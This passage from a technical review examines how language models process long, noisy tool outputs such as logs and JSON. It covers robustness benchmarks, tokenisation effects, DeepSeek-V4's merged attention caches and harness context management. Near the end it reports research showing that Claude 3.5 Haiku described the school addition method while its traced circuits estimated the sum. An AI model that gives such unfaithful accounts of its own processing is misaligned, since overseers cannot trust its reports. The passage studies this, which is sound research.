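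This correction still leaves two problems. After the first layer, a value vector can contain information from other positions, so a head that attends to a newline may be reading the host name before it. Later layers may also not use what the head has written, or may cancel it. Chen responds that the objection, which goes back to Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), doesn't apply to a study that manipulates attention. That is a fair defence of the boosting experiments, but it doesn't cover the 80% figure, which comes only from reading the weights.

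## Behaviour on long and noisy tool outputs

Most experiments on attention heads and hidden states use short prompts and models with a few billion parameters. Behavioural tests need only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on long tool outputs and on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

Let $x$ be a log, $q$ a question about it and $g$ a change that leaves the answer intact, such as rewriting the columns as JSON. A model that fully normalised its input would be equally accurate either way:

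$$\mathrm{Acc}\bigl(g(x),q\bigr)=\mathrm{Acc}(x,q).$$

This should hold whether $g$ changes the format, the spelling, the order, the length or the irrelevant text around the records. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that the model normalises its input, since it could have learned to handle each format separately. Unequal accuracy is evidence against full normalisation, but only if the answer can still be recovered from the changed input. Several of the tests below don't meet this condition.

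### Reading JSON and writing code to parse it

Kate and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and 13 open-weight models on 1,298 questions about JSON responses from real web services, on subjects including hotel bookings, aircraft seats and company filings. Responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service. Extractive questions ask for one value, such as db-7's status code. Filtering questions ask for every record that meets a condition, such as the hosts with errors. Aggregation questions ask for a calculation over several records, such as the number of errors.

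The models either answered directly or wrote a Python program to extract the answer. The best accuracy with either method was about 76%. Writing code worked better overall for 13 of the 15 models, and for all 15 on filtering and aggregation questions. On extractive questions, however, 10 of the 15 did better when they answered directly. GPT-4o's individual answers changed as follows when it switched to code:

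| Question type | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 1% | 14% |
| Filtering | 26% | 8% |
| Aggregation | 40% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of all questions of that type.

The main difficulty in filtering and aggregation seems to be working through many records, rather than reading one. Both tasks require checking every record and keeping a list, a count or a sum, which a program does exactly. Extractive questions require little beyond reading, and GPT-4o did worse on those with code. The advantage of code therefore doesn't show that the network fails to build the record structure that the parse-first account attributes to its early layers.

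Adding a schema, which lists the fields and their data types, improved the programs of all 15 models but the direct answers of only seven. If the models had trouble working out the structure of the JSON, the schema should have improved their direct answers more consistently.

The scoring also favoured code, because direct answers often came with extra text, which the strictest measure counted as an error. But accuracy stayed well below 90% even when another language model judged the answers leniently. All the responses were in JSON, so the study doesn't test whether models read the same records equally well when they are laid out in columns.

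### Noise in tool responses

Real tools also return errors, partial data and irrelevant text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, used a language model to add such noise to existing agent benchmarks. They tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, while keeping each task solvable. They then applied the same instructions to every model. The table gives some of the scores on τ²-bench, where agents use tools to help simulated users:

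| Model | No added noise | Noisy tools | Noisy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| o3, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The noise may have been tuned against o3, but noisy tools reduced o3's performance less than any other model's on this benchmark. The noise therefore doesn't seem to exploit one particular model's weaknesses.

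Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Their results show this clearly on τ²-bench but not on VitaBench, a second agent benchmark, where GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.53 to 0.45 with either kind of noise and o3 did slightly worse with noisy users than with noisy tools.

These scores are only indirect evidence about normalisation, because the tool noise included failed calls, missing data, false facts and misleading hints as well as irrelevant text. A model that normalised its input should be able to ignore irrelevant text, but even perfect parsing would not correct a false status code. To catch that error, the model has to notice the inconsistency and check it, which is a different skill.

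### The same text in different tokens

Changing only how the text is split into tokens is a cleaner test, since the text stays the same. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models prompts split into tokens at random or into one token per character. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance with random splits and 91% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 88% and 79%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73% and 62%.

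This robustness is surprising because Llama 2 7B fails on isolated splits like `advance` and `d`. The surrounding words in a full prompt probably help the model recover the meaning.

Even when a model recovers a word from unusual tokens, those tokens still affect later processing. Base models, which haven't had instruction training, answered character-level prompts with misspelled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin", even when the reply was relevant to the request. Both the base and the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly divided word correctly more than 90% of the time. But when asked which of two words was misspelled, they did little better than chance if one was a real misspelling and the other was a correct word in unusual tokens.

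Arithmetic gives even clearer evidence that the original tokens still matter. Llama-3.1's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it divides 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. If the model had converted both groupings into the same internal number, its accuracy would have stayed the same.

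Models are less robust to unusual tokenisation outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random divisions of text into tokens in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser normally splits into more pieces. Within English, models were also more likely to answer incorrectly on questions that normally take more tokens per word. This could be relevant to logs, where identifiers often take many tokens, but the benchmarks used ordinary questions and answers.

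### Garbled text

Models can also understand text that looks like nonsense. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with a normal passage, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search program then replaced tokens one at a time, keeping changes that made it easier for two models to reconstruct the original. The result mixed some of the original words with fragments of code and other languages. Five further models, including GPT-4o, answered questions about both the shuffled and the optimised versions:

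| Average accuracy | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple maths problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimised text is a poor stand-in for a damaged log, because the search selected text that language models could understand. The shuffled text resembles a damaged log more closely, and the models did much worse on it. But shuffling can also destroy information. One of the maths problems describes seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. If the words are out of order, even a careful reader may not know which number belongs to which animal.

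Duan and colleagues argue that the models pick out the relevant words and then use the question to work out their order. As evidence, they report that the hidden states for the garbled and normal versions became much more similar once the question began. Because of the causal mask, the question can't change the states at earlier positions, so the increase must come from later ones. Those positions contain the same question in both runs, which would make their states more similar even if the models hadn't worked out the word order.

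### Length without a retrieval problem

When Kate and colleagues lengthened JSON responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens by adding records, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. At 80,000 tokens, models tended to do better when the record with the answer was near the end. Moving that record changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. But every added record resembles the one with the answer, so a longer response also gives the model more chances to pick the wrong record.

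In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of input length. They divided short problems into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24%.

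The recitations count strongly against the strict gist account, because the exact text was still available after 30,000 more tokens. But they don't prove that the model retrieved the evidence when it solved the problem. It may find a passage when asked to copy it, yet give that passage too little attention when choosing an answer.

Accuracy also fell when the filler was less distracting. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, Llama-3.1-8B lost 48 points on a task of summing three listed variables. It lost up to 20% when the spaces came before the evidence, so a long gap between evidence and question can't be the only cause. When Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 20 to 50 points, depending on the task.

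Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of spaces in the input, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on MMLU and 7 on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths. The results for Claude are unreliable because two of its four rows are identical and the paper gives two version numbers for the model.

### What the masking test measures

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reproduced the accuracy loss from masked filler on MMLU with two small models, then added a control with the same filler left visible. The task was to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99% of the time when it could attend to the filler, but 48 to 54% of the time when the filler was masked. Masking leaves a large gap in the position numbers, and the model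 never saw such a gap in training, so the loss from masking is not purely due to length.

Filler made of spaces can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as many tokens of spaces. Du and colleagues used two kinds of filler to remove distraction, but the filler itself may have caused much of the loss. However, Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens, so longer neutral text might still impair reasoning.

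In the retrieval task, accuracy fell most when sentences gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without such sentences and between 25 and 52% with one or more. Liu interprets this as competition for attention. But there is no reason in the text to prefer one code over another, so part of the loss is unavoidable.

A perfect reader with two equally plausible codes would give each a probability of one half. On the logarithmic scale that Liu uses, it would lose $\ln 2\approx0.69$, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 on average with one rival code. With two rivals, a perfect reader would lose $\ln 3\approx1.10$, while the model lost 2.24. About half the loss would therefore remain even for a perfect reader.

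Sentences about other things, such as the code of a different object, had little effect at these lengths. This is encouraging for tool output, because those sentences are the closest match to log lines about other hosts. The experiment can't show whether similar lines do more harm in longer texts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

The share of attention on the correct sentence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the result doesn't show that weak attention caused the errors.

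Evidence from newer models is limited but suggests that extra length does less harm. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded prompts for visual puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. When the prompts grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. But the shortest prompts already had about 99,000 tokens, so the test could not detect any loss at shorter lengths. In Du and colleagues' experiments, much of the loss occurred within the first 7,000 tokens.

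Context length also tends to grow with the number of steps an agent has taken. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared runs with normal and padded contexts. Padding lowered agents' success rate at every number of steps, but each doubling of the steps reduced the odds of success by about a third with or without padding. The paper therefore attributes the decline mainly to the number of dependent steps. An agent that fails late in a long run may have made an earlier mistake rather than had trouble reading its latest tool output.

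### Repeating the prompt

If the causal mask partly explains why it matters whether a question comes before or after a document, giving the model the whole prompt twice should help, because every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, including the question.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested prompt repetition on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without written reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was lenient ($p<0.1$), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about three or four improvements and as many losses.

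The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the causal-mask explanation predicts. The largest gain was on a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, so the improvement must come from the repeated text, not just the added length.

The experiment doesn't separate two possible benefits of repetition. In the second copy, the document's tokens can attend to the question, and each part of the document can also attend to all the other parts. Repeating only the document before asking the question would provide the second benefit without the first.

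*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering datasets. This fits the causal-mask explanation if the extra copies came after the passage, because the passage's tokens couldn't attend to them.

### Writing out the relevant lines

A model can also normalise its input in writing. For example, before answering the question about the log, it could write `db-2: 503, db-7: 504`. This puts the two errors in the same format and leaves out the timestamps and the warning.

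Unlike normalisation at the log's own positions, rewriting the log in the model's output takes several passes, which can use the question to select what matters. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input. If it wrongly writes 503 for db-7, the error may mislead the rest of its reasoning even though the original log is still correct.

Du and colleagues tested a two-step version of this method. The model first recited the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a new prompt without the long context. On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without the padding, so shortening the context can't account for the entire benefit. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two long-document tasks.

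This method combines extraction with deletion. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, usually still has the original text in its context. To measure how much extraction alone helps, researchers could have the model recite the evidence and then answer with the original text still in its context.

Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by repeating parts of the user's request. When they asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in only five of 28 tests and worsened them in one. They suggest that the written reasoning already provides the repetition. This is plausible, but reasoning also raises accuracy on many tasks, which leaves less room for improvement.

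Written reasoning helps some models much more than others. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested models on finding letters by their position in a list of 20. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy from 63% to 94%, but did little for models with 2 or 4 billion parameters. The larger model still often made mistakes when counting from the end.

The results for noisy tools are similarly mixed. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score by 0.23 without reasoning and 0.16 with it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost slightly more with reasoning than without. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in the prompt, found that more models benefited from greater reasoning effort at long context lengths than at short ones. All the models still did worse as the context grew.

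Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred distracting tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts could halve it. On a set of competition maths problems, long inputs reduced accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones. Shorter reasoning is another way that long inputs can cause errors, even if the model reads every relevant line correctly.

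### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Suppose a model reports that db-7 returned 503 instead of 504. The answer alone doesn't identify the cause, but further tests can separate some of the possibilities:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The harness removed the record | Inspect the text that entered the network |
| The model's states no longer distinguish 504 from 503 | Ask for an exact copy of the record: a correct copy rules this out |
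| An attention head read the status from db-2's record | Redirect that head to db-7's record and see if the answer changes |
| Later layers favoured 503 although a head had copied 504 | Strengthen the head's output and see if the answer changes |
| The written reasoning contained the wrong code | Correct the code in the reasoning and let the model continue |

A failed copy is less informative than a correct one, because the model may have lost the information or may have been unable to find or use it. Similarly, when accuracy falls as the input gets longer, the cause could be over-squashing, weaker attention to the evidence, unfamiliar positions, shorter reasoning or a combination of these.

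Outsiders can usually run only text-based tests on commercial models. With these they can establish, for instance, that GPT-4o is more robust than Mistral Large on long JSON responses, but not whether GPT-4o normalises the records better or is just better at finding the right one.

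## Systems that compress the input by design

Some recent models and much of the software around them compress the input by design, so researchers don't have to infer the compression from probes or wrong answers. Inside the attention layers, a model can merge or skip vectors it has already computed from the text. The surrounding software, called the harness, shortens or removes text before the network receives it. Either process can make the model lose the same detail, but only a loss in the harness is visible in the text that entered the network.

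### Merged entries in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models from DeepSeek that accept up to a million tokens. An ordinary KV cache for that much text would use a lot of memory, and the model would have to read all of it for every new token. Most V4 layers therefore replace the keys and values of several tokens with one merged entry. These layers alternate between two types. One merges at 4 to 1 and reads only selected merged entries, and the other merges at 128 to 1 and reads all of its merged entries. Both also keep unmerged entries for the 128 most recent tokens.

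For a log of 100,000 tokens, a 4-to-1 layer stores 25,000 entries. The smaller model, V4-Flash, selects 512 of them for each query, about 2%, and the larger V4-Pro selects 1,024. A 128-to-1 layer stores about 781 entries, and each query attends to all of them.

Each entry in a 4-to-1 layer draws on eight tokens, its own block of four and the block before it. Let $C^a_j$ and $C^b_j$ be two learned projections of the hidden state of token $j$, each 512 numbers long. The entry for block $i$ is

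$$c_i=\sum_{j\in\text{block }i}s^a_j\odot C^a_j+\sum_{j\in\text{block }i-1}s^b_j\odot C^b_j ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The weights $s$ are positive and add up to one over the eight tokens, separately in each coordinate. An entry can therefore take some coordinates mostly from `db` and others mostly from `7`, which preserves more than a plain average would. The overlap between entries should also help when a block boundary cuts through a name.

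The merging weights depend on the tokens' hidden states and their places in the block. Because of the causal mask, a question that comes after the log can't influence how the model merges it, but the question does influence which entries the model reads. A small component called the indexer scores each earlier entry $s$ for the query at position $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s).$$

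Here $k_s$ is a short key for the merged entry, the $q_{t,h}$ are 64 short query vectors computed at position $t$, $w_{t,h}$ are their weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then reads the entries with the highest scores. The model therefore still scans the whole log, but with much less computation than full attention.

The limit of 512 could matter for questions about many records at once. If an error record needs at least two entries, one for the host and one for the status, a single query in one layer can read at most 256 records. The model can still list more than that, because it selects entries again in each layer and for each new token of the answer, but counting them in one step would be harder.

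### Merging states, not text

The 4-to-1 and 128-to-1 layers merge hidden states, which may already contain information from surrounding text. V4-Flash starts with two layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens and merge nothing. By the third layer, a token's state can hold information from about 250 tokens back, and the model may have already combined the tokens of short names like `db-7`. V4-Pro merges 128 positions at a time from its first layer, where the states are still little more than token embeddings.

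Every token of the log also keeps its own hidden state through all the layers during prefill. Only the cache has fewer positions, which limits what later tokens can read. Once `504` is more than 128 tokens back, heads can no longer read its individual key and value, which they could in a standard transformer. They have to recover the code from a cache entry that also contains neighbouring tokens. The log in the running example is short enough to fit, along with the question, inside the unmerged window.

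The 128-to-1 layers are the closest of these designs to the gist account. Unlike the learned summaries at newline tokens, their entries have fixed boundaries, which can fall in the middle of a record. V4 stores 448 of an entry's 512 numbers with 8 bits each and the other 64 with 16 bits each, for a total of 4,608 bits. This suggests a rough capacity of 36 bits per token, more than twice the 17 needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 128,000.

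An entry could in principle, then, record all 128 tokens exactly, but this is unlikely in practice. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues optimised for individual texts used only about 7% of their bits. At that rate, an entry would hold about 2.5 bits per token, which may be enough for predictable text but not for random identifiers. Still, entries in different layers can store different details, and the 4-to-1 layers have 32 times as many entries.

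### Retrieval from a million tokens

DeepSeek tested the V4 models on two tasks with contexts of a million tokens. MRCR measures retrieval from the context, and CorpusQA is closer to answering real questions about a large collection of documents.

| Model | Written reasoning | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | None | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4-Flash | Maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4-Pro | None | 44.7 | 35.6 |
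| V4-Pro | Maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, retrieval is very stable up to 128,000 tokens and gets visibly worse beyond that. These scores don't isolate the effect of merging, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. A fair test would compare two models trained identically except for the merging.

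V4-Flash merges its cache in the same way whether or not it writes out its reasoning, yet its MRCR score more than doubles when it writes the reasoning out. Much of the information that it failed to report without reasoning must therefore have been available in the merged cache. The model failed to find or use that information, although merging may have made that harder.

### A possible reading stage in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

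The next model in the series comes closer to a literal parse-first design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer network whose first 20 layers form a causal encoder and whose last 20 form a decoder. A causal encoder reads only from left to right, unlike the encoder of the original transformer.

In an ordinary model, each layer computes keys and values from its own input. In V4.1-Flash, all 20 decoder layers share one set of keys and values for distant text, computed from the hidden states after layer 20. The decoder therefore only has to process the last 128 tokens of the prompt during prefill, while the encoder processes the whole prompt. This nearly halves the computation, and DeepSeek reports that performance stayed comparable to its baseline's.

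For a log line more than 128 tokens from the end of the prompt, all processing at the line's own positions stops at layer 20. If the model links `db-7` to `504` at those positions, it has to do so by then. A parsing stage is a range of layers that works out the structure of the input and finishes with it before later layers use it. The architecture guarantees that the earlier layers finish first, but not that they work out the structure, since they might only preserve the tokens in a convenient form.

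The question and answer tokens also pass through the encoder, where they can attend to the log. The model may therefore pick out the relevant records before the decoder begins, in which case the encoder would be doing part of the reasoning.

DeepSeek has published the weights, so researchers could test both points. They could run a second log in which a distant record names db-9 instead of db-7, then copy that record's layer-20 states into the original run just before the decoder reads them. If the answer changed to db-9, the decoder would be getting the host from these states. If it stayed at db-7, the name had probably already passed into the question's tokens inside the encoder. To test normalisation, they could compare the layer-20 states for the same record in columns and in JSON, since processing of the log stops at that layer.

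V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens than V4-Flash. Apart from two initial layers that read only recent tokens, its encoder merges at 2 to 1, and its decoder doesn't merge at all. For the 100,000-token log, the two designs compare as follows:

| Layers | Entries stored for the log | Entries read per query |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 4 to 1 | 25,000 | 512 |
| V4-Flash, 128 to 1 | 781 | 781 |
| V4.1-Flash, encoder | 50,000 | 512 |
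| V4.1-Flash, decoder | 100,000 | 512 |

All these layers also read the recent unmerged tokens. The main cache of V4.1-Flash is still about a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's, because groups of layers share entries and the software stores most numbers in 4 bits. It takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for the log. At about four characters per token, the text would take about 0.4 megabytes. The "compressed" cache is therefore small compared with other caches, but more than 200 times as large as the text it represents.

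Selection may be the bigger risk in this design. The first decoder layer scores the whole log and selects a pool of up to 16,384 positions, about 16% of the total. Later decoder layers can select only from this pool, so they cannot read a record for this query if the pool leaves it out. They can still use whatever the encoder has copied to the question's positions, and the first layer selects a new pool for the next token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* acknowledges that selection errors could reduce the model's abilities in cases DeepSeek has not tested.

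### Compressors trained for the purpose

A separate network can also compress the input before it reaches the main model. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters to turn each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector. A model with 4 billion parameters then reads these vectors instead of the text. At 16 tokens per vector, it would receive the 100,000-token log as 6,250 vectors. The gist account is literally true of this system, since the main model has no access to the original tokens.

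Making this work took nearly 400 billion tokens of continued pre-training for each version, with compressed and ordinary passages alternating. The researchers also trained the main model to reproduce compressed texts so that the vectors would retain details for exact retrieval. In early experiments, freezing the main model worked much worse than training it as well. An ordinary language model apparently can't use such vectors well without adapting to them, which makes it less likely that it already works from something similar.

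Li and colleagues report that their system balances accuracy, speed and memory better than earlier compression methods. It was also nearly lossless when it compressed the model's own reasoning on a set of maths problems. But on difficult searches for a hidden detail, it did much better as an agent that could skim the compressed text and call a tool to restore a relevant passage. The compressed version must therefore have lost some details or made them hard to use.

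### Models that declare what they will read

In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) kept the full cache but reduced how much of it a model reads while writing. They divided long inputs into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. As it reasons, the model writes a tag specifying whether it will read the whole input, only certain segments, or only its own text so far. The software then blocks attention to the rest of the input, except the question and instructions, which always stay visible. Because the tag controls the model's attention, it doesn't have to accurately describe what the model would have attended to without it.

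The researchers used existing models without further training. Across 15 long-context tasks, the total number of tokens attended to per response fell by 45.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 19.6% for Qwen-3.6-27B, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points respectively. For Qwen, the reduction in tokens ranged from 6% to 31% across three runs. The researchers chose tasks that suited the method, and on six other sets of questions it reduced accuracy or increased the number of tokens attended to.

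With blocking, the models attended to about half of the preceding tokens over the course of a response. A control run with the same instructions but no blocking produced longer responses, so Gemma attended to 50% more tokens than normal and Qwen to 35% more, with almost no change in average accuracy. The blocking therefore caused both the reduction in attended tokens and the small loss of accuracy.

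This is good evidence that these models don't need to attend to everything at every step, even if an unrestricted model spreads some attention over the whole input. But a model that attends to only one segment may still use information from earlier text, because the segment's keys and values were computed during prefill, when its tokens could attend to all the earlier ones.

The leading closed models may use any of these methods or none. Their developers disclose little about attention design, so claims about how these models store a long log are mostly guesses.

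### Truncation, summaries, clearing and files

Harnesses change the text itself, most crudely by truncating it. In the simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, the limit of 100,000 characters left only the beginning and end of longer reports. The longest report had about 847,000 characters, so at most 12% of it reached the model, and no attention design can recover the rest.

Summarisation replaces the old text with new text, which the network then processes from scratch. If a summary replaces the name db-7 with "several failing database hosts", the name is no longer in the input, however precisely the model represented it before. The loss is much more complete than when four positions in a cache are merged, but an engineer can see it by reading the summary.

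In its guidance on context, Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results. The hidden states of tokens written after a result can also contain information from it. If the harness deletes the result and the software recomputes the cache, those states lose that information too. The model then keeps only what it wrote down from the result, such as `db-7: 504` in its notes.

Harnesses can clear the model's reasoning too. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the software deleted earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that agents had to reconstruct their view of the problem each time, so with V4 the software keeps all the reasoning in conversations that use tools. It still deletes old reasoning in ordinary chats. The model may also still lose its earlier reasoning if agent software passes tool results to it as user messages, even though the text of the results is the same.

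Finally, a harness can save a long output to a file and give the model a short preview or a pointer. Zhang and colleagues cite engineering posts on this by Anthropic, the code-editor company Cursor and the agent-software company LangChain. The full text is still available, but the model reads it only if it opens the file. The study also reviews earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In one, saving search results to files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of harness and model. In another, saving a database's description to files slightly helped the strongest models and hurt open-weight ones.

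The agent software that runs a model can affect its results. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares eight configurations of this software on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and the same model solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the tasks. The configurations differ in their instructions and tools as well as in context management, so context management can't explain the whole range.

### One report, delivered in two ways

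In the simulator study, Zhang and colleagues could distinguish what an agent computed from what it read. They used 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a chemistry program that always gives the same output for the same input. They mainly compared pasting in the report with giving the agent the report's table of contents.

Because the program is deterministic, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had set up. For the questions with numerical answers, they checked whether a simulation had produced the correct value, whether that value had reached the agent, and whether the agent had answered with it.

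| Model | Delivery | Computed the value | Received it, if computed | Answered with it, if received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted in | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 computed the correct value about as often with the table of contents as with pasted reports, but with the table of contents they received it less often and used it less often when they did. Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.2 gives $0.650\times0.966\times0.953\approx60\%$ for pasted reports and 47% for the table of contents. Its overall accuracy fell less, by 7.9 percentage points across all runs, partly because agents sometimes chose the right option without seeing the value. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 11.3 points. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet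 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear change.

GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy was not statistically significant in this comparison, so the researchers ran a stricter one. They stopped each of its runs after the first successful simulation, then continued from that point twice, once with the report pasted in and once with a table of contents. Over three repetitions of 131 questions, accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Both continuations used the same simulation, so the difference must come from how the results were delivered.

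When given the table of contents, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60% of runs. They usually answered from one of their own output files instead, which gave more digits. They often cut off the extra digits rather than rounding, as when GPT-5.1 turned 2.75065 into 2.750. The wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit.

Telling the agents how to round didn't help. Another instruction named the report as the authoritative source and explained that it used the same precision as the answer options. With that instruction, the agents opened the report in almost every run and answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the correct value. Pasting in every report short enough to fit, with no added instruction, worked nearly as well. GPT-5.2 returned to about its original accuracy with either change, while GPT-5.1 recovered only part of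 its loss.

The accuracy loss depends on questions where the last digit matters. On other questions, a value with more digits might be just as good or better. Skipping the report is more general, since GPT-5.4 also did so on 97 of 145 questions without answer options. All the models ran without extended reasoning, and newer models may behave differently.

Most of these errors arose outside the network, but the printed form of a number also seems to have influenced the answer, which bears on whether the models normalise their input. When rounding and truncation led to different options, the GPT models chose the truncated one 72% of the time if it exactly matched the first digits of the number in the file, but only 39% of the time if the file and the option used different notations. The questions in the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

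## What models say about how they read

Outsiders can't patch a commercial model, but they can ask it how it read a log. After naming db-2 and db-7, the model might reply that it parsed each line into fields, that it formed an overall picture of the log, or that it attended to every token at once. These replies match the three accounts, and a model could give any of them without access to the process it describes. Its training text very probably includes instructions for parsing logs, advice on skimming documents and explanations of transformers, which would be enough for it to word each reply fluently.

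A model's account of how it read its input is evidence about that process only if the account would have been different had the model read the input differently. Checking this requires knowing or controlling what happened inside the network, which researchers have managed for a few simple tasks.

### How a model explained a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated its feed-forward layers with features, units that respond to recognisable patterns, and followed how the features influenced each other and the answer. Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the sum, ending in a feature for sums near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95.

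When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They also traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model hadn't switched to the school method. Its explanation is partly right, since the ones digits, 6 and 9, do determine the last digit, but the trace showed the model estimating the total instead of carrying a 1.

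Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shapes its circuits for addition without anyone describing them. People often write that they searched a log for the lines marked ERROR, so a model could easily say it did the same, however it actually read the log.

This is a single case, and the tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why a head attended to one position and not another. But the features aren't limited to sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in an untidy table of astronomical measurements. An observation started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. An explanation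 in terms of rows and durations would sound reasonable but omit the addition step.

### Detecting a planted concept

Instead of tracing a natural process, researchers can put something into the hidden states and ask whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, did this with Anthropic's models. The experimenter computes a vector $v_c$ for a concept such as bread, by subtracting the activations for neutral prompts from those for prompts about bread, and adds it to the residual stream at one layer:

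$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha v_c .$$

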